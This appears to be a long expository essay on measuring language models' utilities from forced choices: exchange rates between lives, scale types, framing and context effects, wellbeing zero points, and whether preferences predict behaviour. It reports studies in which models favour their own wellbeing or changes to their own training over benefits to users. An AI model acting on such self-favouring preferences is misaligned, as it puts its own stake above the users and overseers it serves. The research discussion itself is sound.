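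In the best-known rate of this kind, Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives. They also found that it valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. In a comparison of years of healthy life for particular individuals, it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are out of date, but later studies still use the method.

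### From choices to a rate

For each good, such as lives in Japan, Mazeika and colleagues write outcomes with different quantities and fit a utility to each, using the same forced choices as before. They then draw a curve through the utilities:

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the quantity and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope a describes how strongly utility responds to quantity, and b is the utility of a single unit, because ln 1 = 0. On this curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100.

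To find an exchange rate, we look for quantities with equal utility. N units of X are as good as M units of Y when

a_X ln N + b_X = a_Y ln M + b_Y.

If both goods have the same slope a, this simplifies to

N/M = exp[(b_Y − b_X)/a],

which is the same for every quantity. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, a rate of ten to one means that the utilities of one Japanese life and one American life differ by 2.3 times the slope.

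Mazeika and colleagues report that the curve often fits very well. Zhou and Ackerman tested newer models for a more basic requirement, that saving more members of the same religion, species or country should have a higher utility than saving fewer. The average rank correlation between number and utility was 0.9998. This is strong evidence that the models rank quantities in the right order, but any rising curve would pass the same test.

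The exchange rate is very sensitive to the slope because we divide by it. Suppose b differs by 1 between two goods. The exchange rate is then about 7 to 1 if the slope is 0.5, but about 22,000 to 1 if the slope is 0.1. An enormous rate may therefore result from the model hardly responding to quantity, rather than from a vast difference in how it values the goods. If the questions only went up to 1,000 units, the figure of 22,000 would also extrapolate far beyond the quantities the model compared.

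### Ties and ratios

"Ten American lives are as good as one Japanese life" is a statement of indifference. If both outcomes have a utility of 1.0, we can double the utilities, add 1 to them or cube them and they stay equal, so the statement is meaningful even on an ordinal scale.

The tie usually falls between quantities that the model has compared, so its exact position depends on the fitted curve. If we cubed all the utilities and fitted a new logarithmic curve, we would generally get a different rate, even though the model's choices hadn't changed. A researcher can avoid this by asking the model to choose directly between ten American lives and one Japanese life, then varying the number of American lives until the model picks each option equally often.

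"One Japanese life has twice the utility of one American life" is a much stronger claim. Suppose the fitted utilities are 1.0 and 0.5, a ratio of 2. Adding 1 to every utility gives 2.0 and 1.5, a ratio of 1.33. Subtracting 0.75 instead gives 0.25 and −0.25, a ratio of −1. An interval scale permits both changes, so none of these ratios describes the model. The exchange rate doesn't determine the zero point either. With a slope of 0.5, a ten-to-one rate is compatible with utilities of 1.15 and 0 for the two lives, or 101.15 and 100.

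### One rate or many?

A single exchange rate also requires equal slopes. Suppose U = ln N for good X and U = 0.8 ln N + 1 for good Y. One unit of Y has a utility of 1, which equals the utility of e, or about 2.7, units of X. But the rate changes with the quantity:

| Units of Y | Equally good number of X | X per unit of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 17 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 108 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 683 | 0.68 |
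| 10,000 | 4,308 | 0.43 |

The curves cross at about 148 units. The model values Y more below that quantity and X more above it, so it doesn't value either good more at every quantity.

Even at one unit, the rate depends on whether we start with X or Y. One unit of Y is worth 2.7 of X, but one unit of X is worth 0.29 of Y, which implies 3.5 units of X per unit of Y. Mazeika and colleagues combine forward and backward comparisons so that the rates are reciprocal, but their description of the method gives no formula for unequal slopes. One natural choice is the geometric mean, which is 3.1 here. On these curves, that rate is exact only for about half a unit of Y.

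A researcher could check whether one rate is enough by multiplying both sides by the same number. If ten American lives tie with one Japanese life, a hundred should tie with ten, and a thousand with a hundred. A rate that passes this test could still change when the question is asked as part of a different task, as Trhlik and colleagues found.

### Additive conjoint measurement

When the slopes are equal, the utility of saving N people in a country is the sum of a score for the country, b, and a score for the number, a ln N. Many everyday judgements might also add up separate scores. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of choosing a flat, where the overall score could be the sum of scores for size, location and cost.

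In 1964 Luce and the statistician John Tukey worked out when a ranking of such combinations can be represented by adding scores. Their theory, *additive conjoint measurement*, uses only the order of the combinations, such as whether the chooser ranks 20 people in one country above 10 in another. It needs no gambles or assumptions about noise. If the order meets certain conditions, each country and each number of people can be given a score so that the sums reproduce the ranking. Both sets of scores form interval scales with a common unit. This gave psychologists the substitute they needed for laying rods end to end, because they could use a change in one factor to measure changes in the other.

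One requirement is that the factors don't interfere with each other's order. If one life in Y is better than one in X, then a thousand in Y must also be better than a thousand in X. The goods with crossing curves break this rule. Another condition, *double cancellation*, is harder to see. The following table ranks nine hypothetical outcomes from 1 (worst) to 9 (best):

| | 10 lives saved | 20 lives saved | 40 lives saved |
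|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Country Y | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Country Z | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The ranking looks orderly. Saving more people is always better, and the countries come in the same order in every column. Now compare diagonally. Saving 20 people in X (rank 3) is better than saving 10 in Y (rank 2), and saving 40 in Y (rank 8) is better than saving 20 in Z (rank 7). If f is the score for the country and g the score for the number, then

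f(X) + g(20) > f(Y) + g(10),

f(Y) + g(40) > f(Z) + g(20).

When we add these inequalities, f(Y) and g(20) appear on both sides and cancel, leaving

f(X) + g(40) > f(Z) + g(10).

So 40 people in X should be better than 10 in Z, but the table ranks them lower, at 5 against 6. No scores for countries and numbers can produce this ranking.

No fixed exchange rates can produce the table either. The diagonal comparisons imply that a life in Y is worth less than two in X, and a life in Z less than two in Y. A life in Z must then be worth less than four in X, yet 10 lives in Z rank above 40 in X in the table. Double cancellation is necessary for fixed rates but not sufficient, because the scores for numbers might be additive without being logarithmic.

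A model with this ranking would pass the usual tests because its choices are complete and transitive. A separate utility for each outcome would predict every choice, so held-out accuracy could reach 100%. Nobody appears to have published a double-cancellation test on a language model. Such a test could use the same kind of question, with enough direct comparisons between countries at three or more quantities to tell a real violation from noise.

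Social scientists run "conjoint experiments" on models, but usually to estimate how much each attribute matters, not to test whether the attributes' effects add up. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), 20 models judged whether a country's leader should launch a war. Five attributes, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, were each either low or high. Each model judged all 32 combinations ten times in each of two conditions, for 12,800 answers in total. Double cancellation needs at least three levels of each factor, so it can't be tested with any two of these attributes alone. A researcher could still test it by treating the four combinations of success and domestic support as one factor and the eight combinations of the remaining three attributes as the second.

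### When groups don't add up

The closest evidence on additivity concerns race and gender. *Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies* (Sainath, 2026) fitted Thurstonian utilities to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 15 groups defined by race, gender or both. All three models ranked marginalized groups highest and dominant groups lowest. But adding the separate gaps for race and gender overestimated the largest gap between groups defined by both by 26% to 40%.

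For example, suppose women and men differ by 0.5 in utility, and two racial groups differ by 0.6. Adding these differences gives a predicted gap of 1.1 between women of one racial group and men of the other. If the measured gap is 0.85, the prediction is 29% too high.

This counts against adding up fitted utilities, and therefore against estimating the worst bias from separate audits of race and gender. The models may still satisfy additive conjoint measurement, which depends only on order. The fitted scale may compress large gaps, so that a true gap of 1.1 appears as 0.85 while every ranking stays the same. The models may also interpret "a woman" as a woman of some particular race, in which case the separate gaps needn't add up to the combined one. Or race and gender may interact in the models' choices. Double cancellation can't separate these explanations here, because it requires three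 levels of each factor and the table has only two genders. Crossing the combined groups with numbers of people would provide the missing levels.

Sainath also found the hierarchy in models before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and reports that tuning amplified it several-fold. This figure is a ratio of differences, so it is meaningful without a zero point, but only if the unit is the same before and after tuning. If tuning made the answers more decisive about everything, all the gaps would grow, including those unrelated to race or gender.

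### Looking for zero

The obvious candidate for a true zero is the outcome "nothing changes". A researcher could add it to the list, fit its utility and subtract that utility from the others. Suppose saving one Japanese life has a utility of 1.0, saving one American life 0.5, and "nothing changes" 0.25. After subtraction, the utilities of saving the Japanese and American lives are 0.75 and 0.25, so saving the Japanese life is three times as good as saving the American one.

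The logarithmic curve can't provide this anchor, because ln N falls without limit as N approaches zero. The curve therefore makes saving nobody infinitely worse than saving one person. The researcher would have to measure the outcome with nobody saved separately, or use a curve such as a ln(1 + N), which is zero when N is zero.

The meaning of "no change" is also unclear, because the prompts don't specify a baseline and each model may use a different one. For lives saved, "no change" could mean that the patients die, that they were never ill, or that doctors save them anyway, and each reading gives the scale a different zero point.

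Researchers who study human wellbeing have the same difficulty. Surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) discusses where to put the neutral point, the rating of a life that is neither good nor bad. A neutral point of 5 is arguably too high, because it makes every life below 5 bad. A neutral point of 0 is arguably too low, because then even a life of constant agony couldn't be bad. Any choice in between looks ad hoc. The choice greatly affects how much extending a life is worth. An extra year at 6 is worth one point if neutral is 5 and six points if neutral is 0, while raising someone from 6 to 7 for a year is worth one point in either case.

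For language models, the boldest attempt to find such a point is the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026). It studies "functional wellbeing", meaning behavior that would indicate good or bad welfare in a being with clear moral status, and leaves open whether models are conscious. Center for AI Safety researchers combined self-reports, choices between experiences, and behavior such as ending a conversation early. They report a zero point between good and bad experiences, and scores on either side of it:

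| Type of conversation | Score |
|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 |
| Coding and debugging | +0.70 |
| Legal and compliance tasks | +0.13 |
| Handling nonsensical input | −0.04 |
| Attempts to make the model break its rules | −1.63 |

If the zero is right and the steps are equal, the Center for AI Safety scores support the claim that personal reflection is 3.3 times as good for the model as coding. The ratio would be 9 if the true zero were 0.5 higher, and 2.3 if it were 0.5 lower. Legal tasks and nonsensical input score so close to zero that a small shift in the zero would change their sign. The center also ranks models by the share of their conversations that aren't confidently negative, and finds that larger models are less happy than smaller ones in the same family. That comparison depends on the zero being in the right place for every model.

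Two findings mainly support the scores. Different measures agree more closely in larger models, and models try to end bad experiences when they can. A correlation between measures can't locate a zero, because adding 1 to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Ending conversations is better evidence if models rarely stop just above the proposed zero and often stop just below it. Even then, the zero would mark the point where continuing is as good as stopping, and stopping may not be neutral, for example because it leaves a task unfinished.

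*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) suggests that the two sides of zero may not be symmetric. Berg and Kaiser added a pattern associated with pleasant or unpleasant text to a model's internal activity, without telling the model what the change did. When they gave OLMo-2-32B, an open-weight model, tools to control the pattern, it regularly removed the unpleasant one, more often at higher strengths, but didn't tend to switch on the pleasant one. So "bad" has a clear behavioral meaning for this model, as something it removes, but "good" has no equivalent. The unaltered state isn't obviously a neutral zero either, since the passages models wrote without any added pattern were already mildly positive.

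None of these methods sets a zero point for the value of lives saved. Finding the point at which a model would rather leave a conversation doesn't determine the value of a world in which a stranger survives.

### News or a choice?

The researcher Olli Järviniemi has raised a more basic objection about what the life-comparison questions mean. A reader of the exchange rates probably imagines a rescuer who can save either ten Americans or one Japanese person and must let the others die. But the prompt presents the two options as observations about the world, so a model could take it as a question about which news is better.

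News that ten Americans survived leaves open whether the Japanese patient survived too. The value of news also depends on what the model expected. Suppose a model values every life equally, but expects 90% of patients with a certain illness to survive in a rich country and only 10% in a poor one. Learning that a patient in the rich country survived raises the expected number of survivors by 0.1, while the same news from the poor country raises it by 0.9. News of nine survivors in the rich country is then worth as much as news of one in the poor country, so the questionnaire would yield an exchange rate of nine to one even though the model values the lives equally.

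This could explain why GPT-4o seemed to value lives in Pakistan above lives in the United States. It explains the gap between the United States and Japan less well, since both have advanced hospitals. The pattern could also arise because GPT-4o gives priority to people it assumes are worse off, or because it has learned to favor some nationalities. The "No preference" answers it gave when it had that option don't show which explanation is right.

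Mazeika and colleagues suggest giving all models the same baseline, but this only partly answers the objection. They are mainly concerned with comparisons between models, while in this example a single model has different expectations for different countries. A shared description of the world would remove the problem only if it also stated what would otherwise happen to each group of patients.

Researchers could test the objection by asking the question both as news and as a choice. The choice version would state that both groups will die without treatment and that the model can treat only one. If the ten-to-one rate came from reading the options as news, it should move towards one to one in this version. If it stayed near ten to one, different expectations about who survives couldn't be the cause.

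## What happens to the scale when the wording or setting changes?

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, but a language model only reads descriptions of them. Placing outcomes on any utility scale therefore means assuming that two descriptions of the same outcome have the same utility. Decision theorists call this assumption *description invariance*. It isn't among the axioms for rankings and gambles because those axioms are about outcomes, not the words used to describe them.

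People's choices can change when only the wording does. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that was expected to kill 600. When the researchers described one program as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble that would save 200 on average. When they described the same program as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it.

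What must stay the same when the wording changes depends on the type of scale. A ranking only requires both wordings to produce the same order. If a model's utilities are u under one wording and v under another, an interval scale requires v = ru + s, with the same constants r > 0 and s for every outcome. A wording that made the model more decisive could therefore double every gap between utilities and still preserve the interval scale.

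Only some changes to a prompt test this assumption. A change of *form*, such as a paraphrase, a new label or another language, keeps the question the same, so a model that picks a different option when the label "A" becomes "X" has contradicted itself. A change of *question* replaces the original question with a different one, such as which film to recommend instead of which film the model prefers. The model can give different answers to those two questions without contradicting itself. A change of *deployment context* places the choice inside a task, such as writing a news article.

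### Changes of form

Mazeika and colleagues changed the form of their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and fitted new utilities each time. They translated everything into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish. They changed capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors. They also reworded the question and relabeled the options as "Red" and "Blue", "1" and "2", or "X" and "Y". The utilities correlated strongly across versions, while randomly generated utilities did not. Changing the temperature had almost no effect (r > 0.99).

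In another test, the preference question came after material from a software task, such as a bug report and part of the code. The utilities again stayed stable. This is good evidence that unrelated text doesn't disturb the scale, but it doesn't show whether the scale would stay stable after text that gives a model a reason to reconsider the value of a life.

These are Pearson correlations, which equal 1 exactly when v = ru + s with r > 0, so they suit an interval scale. But a correlation slightly below 1 doesn't show where the differences are. In a varied list, most of the variation in utility comes from the distance between disasters and pleasant surprises, and this can hide large changes among similar outcomes. Suppose 500 outcomes have evenly spaced utilities, and we divide them into ten blocks of 50 neighbors and reverse the order within each block. Every comparison within a block then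 has the opposite result, but the correlation between the old and new utilities is still 0.98.

Exchange rates depend on these small gaps. On a logarithmic curve with a slope of 0.5, raising the utility gap between two countries by 0.25, or about 4% of a scale from −3 to 3, multiplies the exchange rate by e^0.5, which is about 1.65.

### Changes of question

In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) compared rewording a question with asking a different one in a single experiment. Models chose between films from a list of 200, and the researchers fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the choices. They gave four large models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, four versions of the question. In three, they asked which film the model preferred, liked more, or found closer to its taste. In the fourth, they asked which film it would recommend to a general audience.

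The average rank correlation among the first three wordings was between 0.84 and 0.88, depending on the model. Repeated runs with a single wording correlated at 0.83 to 0.93 across the eight models, so rewording the question changed the rankings little more than rerunning it did. But the recommendation ranking correlated with the others at only about 0.26 to 0.31.

Anthropic reported a similar pattern with tasks in its April 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model chose between tasks from a list of 3,600 under several prompts. The rankings correlated at 0.73 to 0.89 across prompts that paraphrased the question casually, said other AI agents would complete the leftover tasks, or asked which task was most enjoyable or most engaging. The ranking of tasks by helpfulness correlated with the model's preferences at only 0.48.

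We can't always tell from a new prompt's wording whether it measures something different. "Most enjoyable" and "most helpful" both seem to differ in meaning from "which would you like to complete", but only "most helpful" produced a very different ranking.

Researchers can also prompt a model to express someone else's preferences. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. This doesn't violate description invariance, since the model was supposed to answer as different people.

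### Who is asking

A prompt that changes only who is asking is harder to interpret. Anthropic offered its models a choice between a small benefit to a user, such as saving a few hours of work, and a change to the model's own situation, such as having input into its training. Claude Mythos Preview had suggested these changes in interviews. The table shows how often two earlier models chose the change to their own situation.

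| Version of the question | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 47% | 40% |
| From "the Anthropic model welfare team" | 80% | 45% |
| With a note that training may make models undervalue their own welfare | 90% | 57% |

Claude Mythos Preview chose the change 59% of the time in the neutral version and at least 83% of the time in the other two. For Opus 4.6, mentioning the welfare team turned a slight preference for helping the user into a clear preference for the change. No permitted change of unit or zero can reverse the order of two options, so rescaling cannot explain this reversal.

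The answers depended much less on how the questions were presented. When Anthropic asked each question 30 times with different wordings and option orders, Mythos Preview departed from its most common answer only 8% of the time. The models' ranking also stayed the same in every version, so the finding that Opus 4.6 chooses these changes more often than Sonnet 4.6 is more reliable than either model's percentage.

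The shift may have occurred because the models gave the answer that a welfare team would like to hear, or because they thought the team would really make the change. The note about training is a leading question.

### Choices inside a writing task

Trhlik and colleagues tested how deployment context affects the choices of five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. They presented the same choices as a bare question and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog. For the writing tasks, they named the task in a line before the options and added a line after them instructing the model to reason within that task. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing "A" or "B". Two experiments produced more than 1.2 million choices.

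In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and the other two were democracy and life expectancy. For each model, trait and pair of contexts, the researchers tested whether the choices differed by more than chance, which they did in 37% of 300 tests. To see whether any change of prompt would have this effect, they also varied the wording and the temperature for Llama 3.3 70B:

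| What changed | Significant differences |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

With a 5% significance threshold, about 5% of tests find a difference when none exists, so the temperature result is what chance would produce. The paraphrase result could also be chance, since 30 independent tests would yield three or more false positives about one time in five. Context clearly matters more, although these figures show only how many differences the tests detected, not how large they were.

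Compared with its own average, every model also favored the Global South (roughly, poorer countries) more in the video script and the Global North more in the bare question. Most utility studies use a bare question, but these results suggest that its answers are not a neutral average of those from other settings.

Some of the differences can't be changes in values. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices about life expectancy, which is a matter of fact, differed significantly in six of the ten pairs of contexts.

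The second experiment used 50 outcomes, including lives saved in seven regions, sums of money, nuclear war and the model's own shutdown. In each context, each model compared every pair 20 times, and the researchers fitted a separate set of Thurstonian utilities. The rank correlation between two contexts averaged 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

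These results are compatible, because the correlation across a varied list can stay high even when outcomes close together in the ranking change order. For example, 14 of the 50 outcomes were a death averted or a year of life added in one of the seven regions. If these 14 were neighbors in the ranking and a new context completely reversed their order, the correlation across all 50 would still be 0.96.

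The 60.8% figure overstates how widespread the changes are, because an outcome counts if it changes significantly in just one of ten pairs of contexts. When each pair is counted separately, 21.9% of the changes were significant, and the average change was 2.5 places. World events such as nuclear war moved least, by 1.4 places on average, while human lives moved by 2.9 and animals by 3.1.

Small changes in rank can still reverse an important comparison. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts. This comparison uses only the order of outcomes, so it doesn't depend on the choice of zero or unit.

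### How far do the ratios shift?

Trhlik and colleagues also measured how the ratios between utilities changed. Ratios are meaningful only if the scale has a zero point, so they set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context. For each pair of outcomes, they divided one utility by the other in each of the five contexts, ignored the sign, and divided the largest result by the smallest.

| Model | Outcomes that changed rank | Median shift in ratios |
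|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 |
| Average | 60.8% | 2.47 |

The factor of 2.47 compares the two most extreme of five contexts, and the typical shift between two contexts was a factor of about 1.55. The comparison with paraphrase and temperature covered only the country rankings, so it doesn't show how much of this shift would also occur between two wordings of the same context.

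The ratios also depend heavily on the position of "no change". If that outcome alone becomes better or worse in a new context, the ratios shift even though the gaps between the other outcomes stay the same. This could easily happen, because "no change" may mean something different in a news article and a school essay. The ratios are especially unstable when a utility is close to zero. For the least stable 5% of pairs, the ratios shifted at least 38-fold, averaged over the models.

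Trhlik and colleagues call these ratios exchange rates, but the exchange rates in the earlier study by Mazeika and colleagues were based on quantities with equal utility. The utility of a life, divided by that of $1 million or $100 million, shifted by a median factor of 1.89. Trhlik and colleagues infer that the monetary value of a life can nearly double, but this ratio doesn't measure how much money has the same utility as a life.

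That would follow if utility were proportional to money. Suppose instead that $1 million has a utility of 1 and every tenfold increase adds 0.2. A life with a utility of 1.2 then ties with $10 million, and a life with a utility of 1.4 ties with $100 million. The life's utility relative to $1 million rises by a factor of only 1.17 while its price rises tenfold, so the prices behind the median of 1.89 could have shifted far more than twofold. Researchers could check by finding the sum of money that ties with a life in each context, which doesn't require utility ratios.

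### Average, separate or redescribe?

Researchers can treat the variation as noise and average over it, report one scale per context, or count the context as part of the outcome.

*Averaging* makes sense when changes of form have small, unsystematic effects. This is true of the three wordings about film preferences, which agree with one another about as well as repeated runs of one wording do. But if contexts shift choices in consistent directions, the average depends on which contexts the researcher includes. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time in three formal contexts and 30% of the time in two informal ones. The average is 54%, so A ranks higher. With two more informal contexts, the average falls to 47% and B ranks higher. The averaged ranking may also match none of the rankings from the separate settings, as in the study of moral choices.

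A researcher could justify the weights by matching them to how often people use the model for each kind of task. The average would then describe the model's choices across that use, but not necessarily its choice in any one conversation.

*One scale per context* is justified if the contexts differ reliably and choices within each context are stable. To test this for news articles, a researcher could write prompts for several newspapers and topics. If the resulting utilities agree with one another better than with those from Reddit prompts, "news article" is a useful category. If they don't, the researcher needs narrower categories or a different way of dividing up the settings. Researchers also can't use separate scales to predict choices in a context nobody has tested. And like the scales of two different models, separate scales have no common zero or unit. Setting "no change" to zero in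 each context gives them a common zero only if "no change" is equally good in all of them, and their units may still differ.

*Counting the context as part of the outcome* removes the inconsistency by definition. "A death averted, in a news article" and "a death averted, in a Reddit post" become two outcomes, which the model can value differently. The experiment's 50 outcomes, each in five contexts, become 250. But the models never compared an outcome in one context with an outcome in another, so the result is still five separate scales.

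The philosopher John Broome discusses a deeper problem with redescribing outcomes in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His character Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle. Maurice can reply that staying at home instead of visiting Rome is a different outcome from staying at home instead of mountaineering, because only the second is cowardly. There are then four outcomes instead of three, and his preferences no longer form a cycle.

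This defense works for any set of choices. A list of 500 outcomes has 124,750 pairs. If we describe each option together with its alternative, we get 249,500 outcomes, each of which appears in only one pair. We can then give every winner a utility of 1 and every loser a utility of 0, and use equal numbers for ties. These utilities fit all the majority choices, even if the model picked at random. Because no outcome appears in two comparisons, the choices can't form a cycle, and the axioms no longer rule out any pattern of choices.

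If outcomes are described so finely that each appears in only one pair, a fit to some of the pairs provides no utilities for the outcomes in the others, so its accuracy on those held-out pairs is no better than chance. A finer description is useful only if the same outcome, described that finely, appears in several comparisons and its utility predicts the results of new ones.

Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's defense then depends on whether it is reasonable to care about cowardice, which we can't learn from his choices alone. By this standard, the letter in front of an option is never part of the outcome, and writing a Reddit post instead of a news article doesn't make an averted death better or worse. The setting may affect what the model should write, because the two texts have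 different readers, but that is separate from which outcome is better. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects.

Other differences belong in the description of an outcome, such as who benefits from it, because a person could reasonably care about them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports tests in which the model chose between changes to its own situation and improvements in how helpful or harmless it was. It chose the change to its situation 19% of the time when the change would benefit itself, and 27% when it would benefit another running copy of Claude.

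A short description can also leave out the consequence that most influences the model's choice. Of the answers in which Mythos 5 chose a change, 73% included the argument that the change would help users. When Anthropic excluded all answers containing this argument, the rate at which the model chose to learn basic facts about itself fell from 67% to 0%. That drop probably exaggerates the importance of helping users, because the argument may appear mainly in answers in which the model chooses the change, and excluding it would then remove mostly those answers.

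A better test would add to the description that users won't be affected, and ask again. If the model no longer chose to learn these facts, the benefit to users would belong in the description. If it still chose to learn them, that benefit couldn't explain the preference. The researcher writes the finer description before seeing the new answers, so those answers could show that the explanation is wrong, whereas Maurice adds his explanation after choosing.

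## Do the fitted utilities describe anything beyond the questionnaire?

If a model's choices formed a perfect ranking in every wording and setting, a representation theorem would guarantee that some utility function reproduces them, but it wouldn't show that the model used anything like that function to make them. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give the example of a bank machine, which we can represent as a human teller with a tireless work ethic even though it isn't one.

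They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty without changing his choices. Holmes now wants Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain plan would put her there, yet he still acts to keep her safe. Because the theorem takes only his choices as input, it assigns him the same utilities as before the blow, and these no longer describe what he wants. Ruling out this case would require an assumption about how desires relate to choices, such as that anyone who reliably protects Adler must want her safe, and the theorem doesn't include one.

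### As-if and realist readings

On a *realist* reading, utilities describe something inside the chooser that causes the choices. On an *as-if* reading, they only summarize the choices and help predict new ones. In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman defended as-if theories with the example of an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he were solving equations about angles and forces. The equations predict his shots well even though he never solves them.

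Some philosophers go further and hold that this is all there is to having preferences. Daniel Dennett argued that a system really has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as having them. This view is attractive for language models because we can apply it without deciding what an inner preference in a neural network would look like.

Meacham and Weisberg pose a dilemma for anyone who identifies a chooser's desires with the utilities in a theorem. If that identification is an empirical claim about people, the evidence is against it. People break the theorem's axioms, and theories such as prospect theory predict their choices better. For example, many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although either trip would save them $10.

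If the claim that people maximize utility is a definition, it can't be false, but then we need a reason to think that the quantity it defines is what we ordinarily mean by desire. We could defend the definition by counting every impulse and habit as part of utility, but that would make the claim trivial. Even a language model's habit of answering "A" could then count as a value.

Their argument concerns people, but it also applies to *Utility Engineering*. Unless "values" means whatever numbers fit the choices, a good fit does not establish that models have values.

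The as-if reading also has a limit. We can use the billiard equations to predict a player's shots without expecting them to predict how he drives home. Similarly, utilities that predicted only answers to "A or B" questions would be a good theory of only those answers. So on either reading, we need to know whether the utilities predict what a model does outside the questionnaire.

### Promising a model what it ranks highly

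Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models, whose fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. The outcomes were policy proposals and numbers of lives saved across religions, countries and animal species. Each model then wrote an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese for a fictional competition. Zhou and Ackerman told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won.

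The researchers had each model write texts in pairs. One prompt named an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, the other named one from the bottom third, and the rest of the prompt was identical. Three language models then judged which text was better without seeing the outcomes. The researchers ran the same kind of comparison with other differences between the prompts:

| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first, excluding ties |
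|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| High-ranked outcome | Project at a children's hospital | 48.6% |
| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so an effect of three points is still possible. The plea for effort had a much larger effect, about 27 points, and improved the texts in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. High-ranked outcomes didn't reliably improve them in any combination. Larger gaps in utility didn't improve the texts either, and models wrote no better to save 1,000 people than when nothing was at stake. On the essay task, the result was the same when the models could reason first.

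Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence that a model's preferences act as incentives. They add that seemingly misaligned preferences are therefore "not necessarily a safety concern".

### Is an incentive a fair test?

Someone can care about an outcome without working harder for it. A translator may hope that one client wins a lawsuit and another loses, and still translate both their documents equally well. Companies train language models to do good work for whoever asks, and this training could outweigh a real preference about the prize.

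The test also assumes that effort has a cost. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning by Δp and costs c. An agent that maximizes expected utility makes the effort when

Δp × [u(prize) − u(no prize)] > c.

People get tired, so c is above zero for them and a bigger prize can justify more effort. If c is zero, the agent should do its best for any prize that is better than nothing. Saving 60 pandas and saving 1,000 people are presumably both better than nothing, so the agent would write equally well for either.

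This explanation implies that the models were already doing their best, but the plea for effort improved their texts. The explanation can hold only if the plea changed what the models thought the judges wanted, which is possible. The plea made the failure reports about 66 words longer and led models to use rarer words in the essays, abstracts and reports. The models might have made these changes because they were trying harder, or because they took the plea as a request for something more elaborate.

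The effect of the harmful causes is the hardest result to interpret. Models wrote worse texts when the prize would benefit a harmful cause, so they can respond to a prize described in this format. This counts against the idea that they ignored the other prizes because they recognized the competition as fictional. However, the researchers chose causes that models had probably learned to avoid in training, and didn't include them in the models' rankings. The drop in quality might be a trained response to harmful requests, or it might mean that utility affects quality only when an outcome is worse than nothing. Ranking the harmful causes with the other outcomes would help separate these explanations.

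Writing quality may also be a poor test of whether a model's preferences affect its behavior. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when an agentic task (one carried out over many steps) leads to a donation, the model's persistence depends on who receives it. Giving up early may be easier for a model than writing a slightly worse essay.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five unnamed frontier models to choose between two possible donation recipients at a time, covering all 2,556 pairs of 72 recipients. They then studied how the same models behaved in separate conversations involving those recipients.

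| Behavior | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | Rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | Rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | Better for preferred recipients in two models, worse in one, no clear relation in two |
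| Completing multi-step tasks to win money for a recipient | No significant effect in any model |

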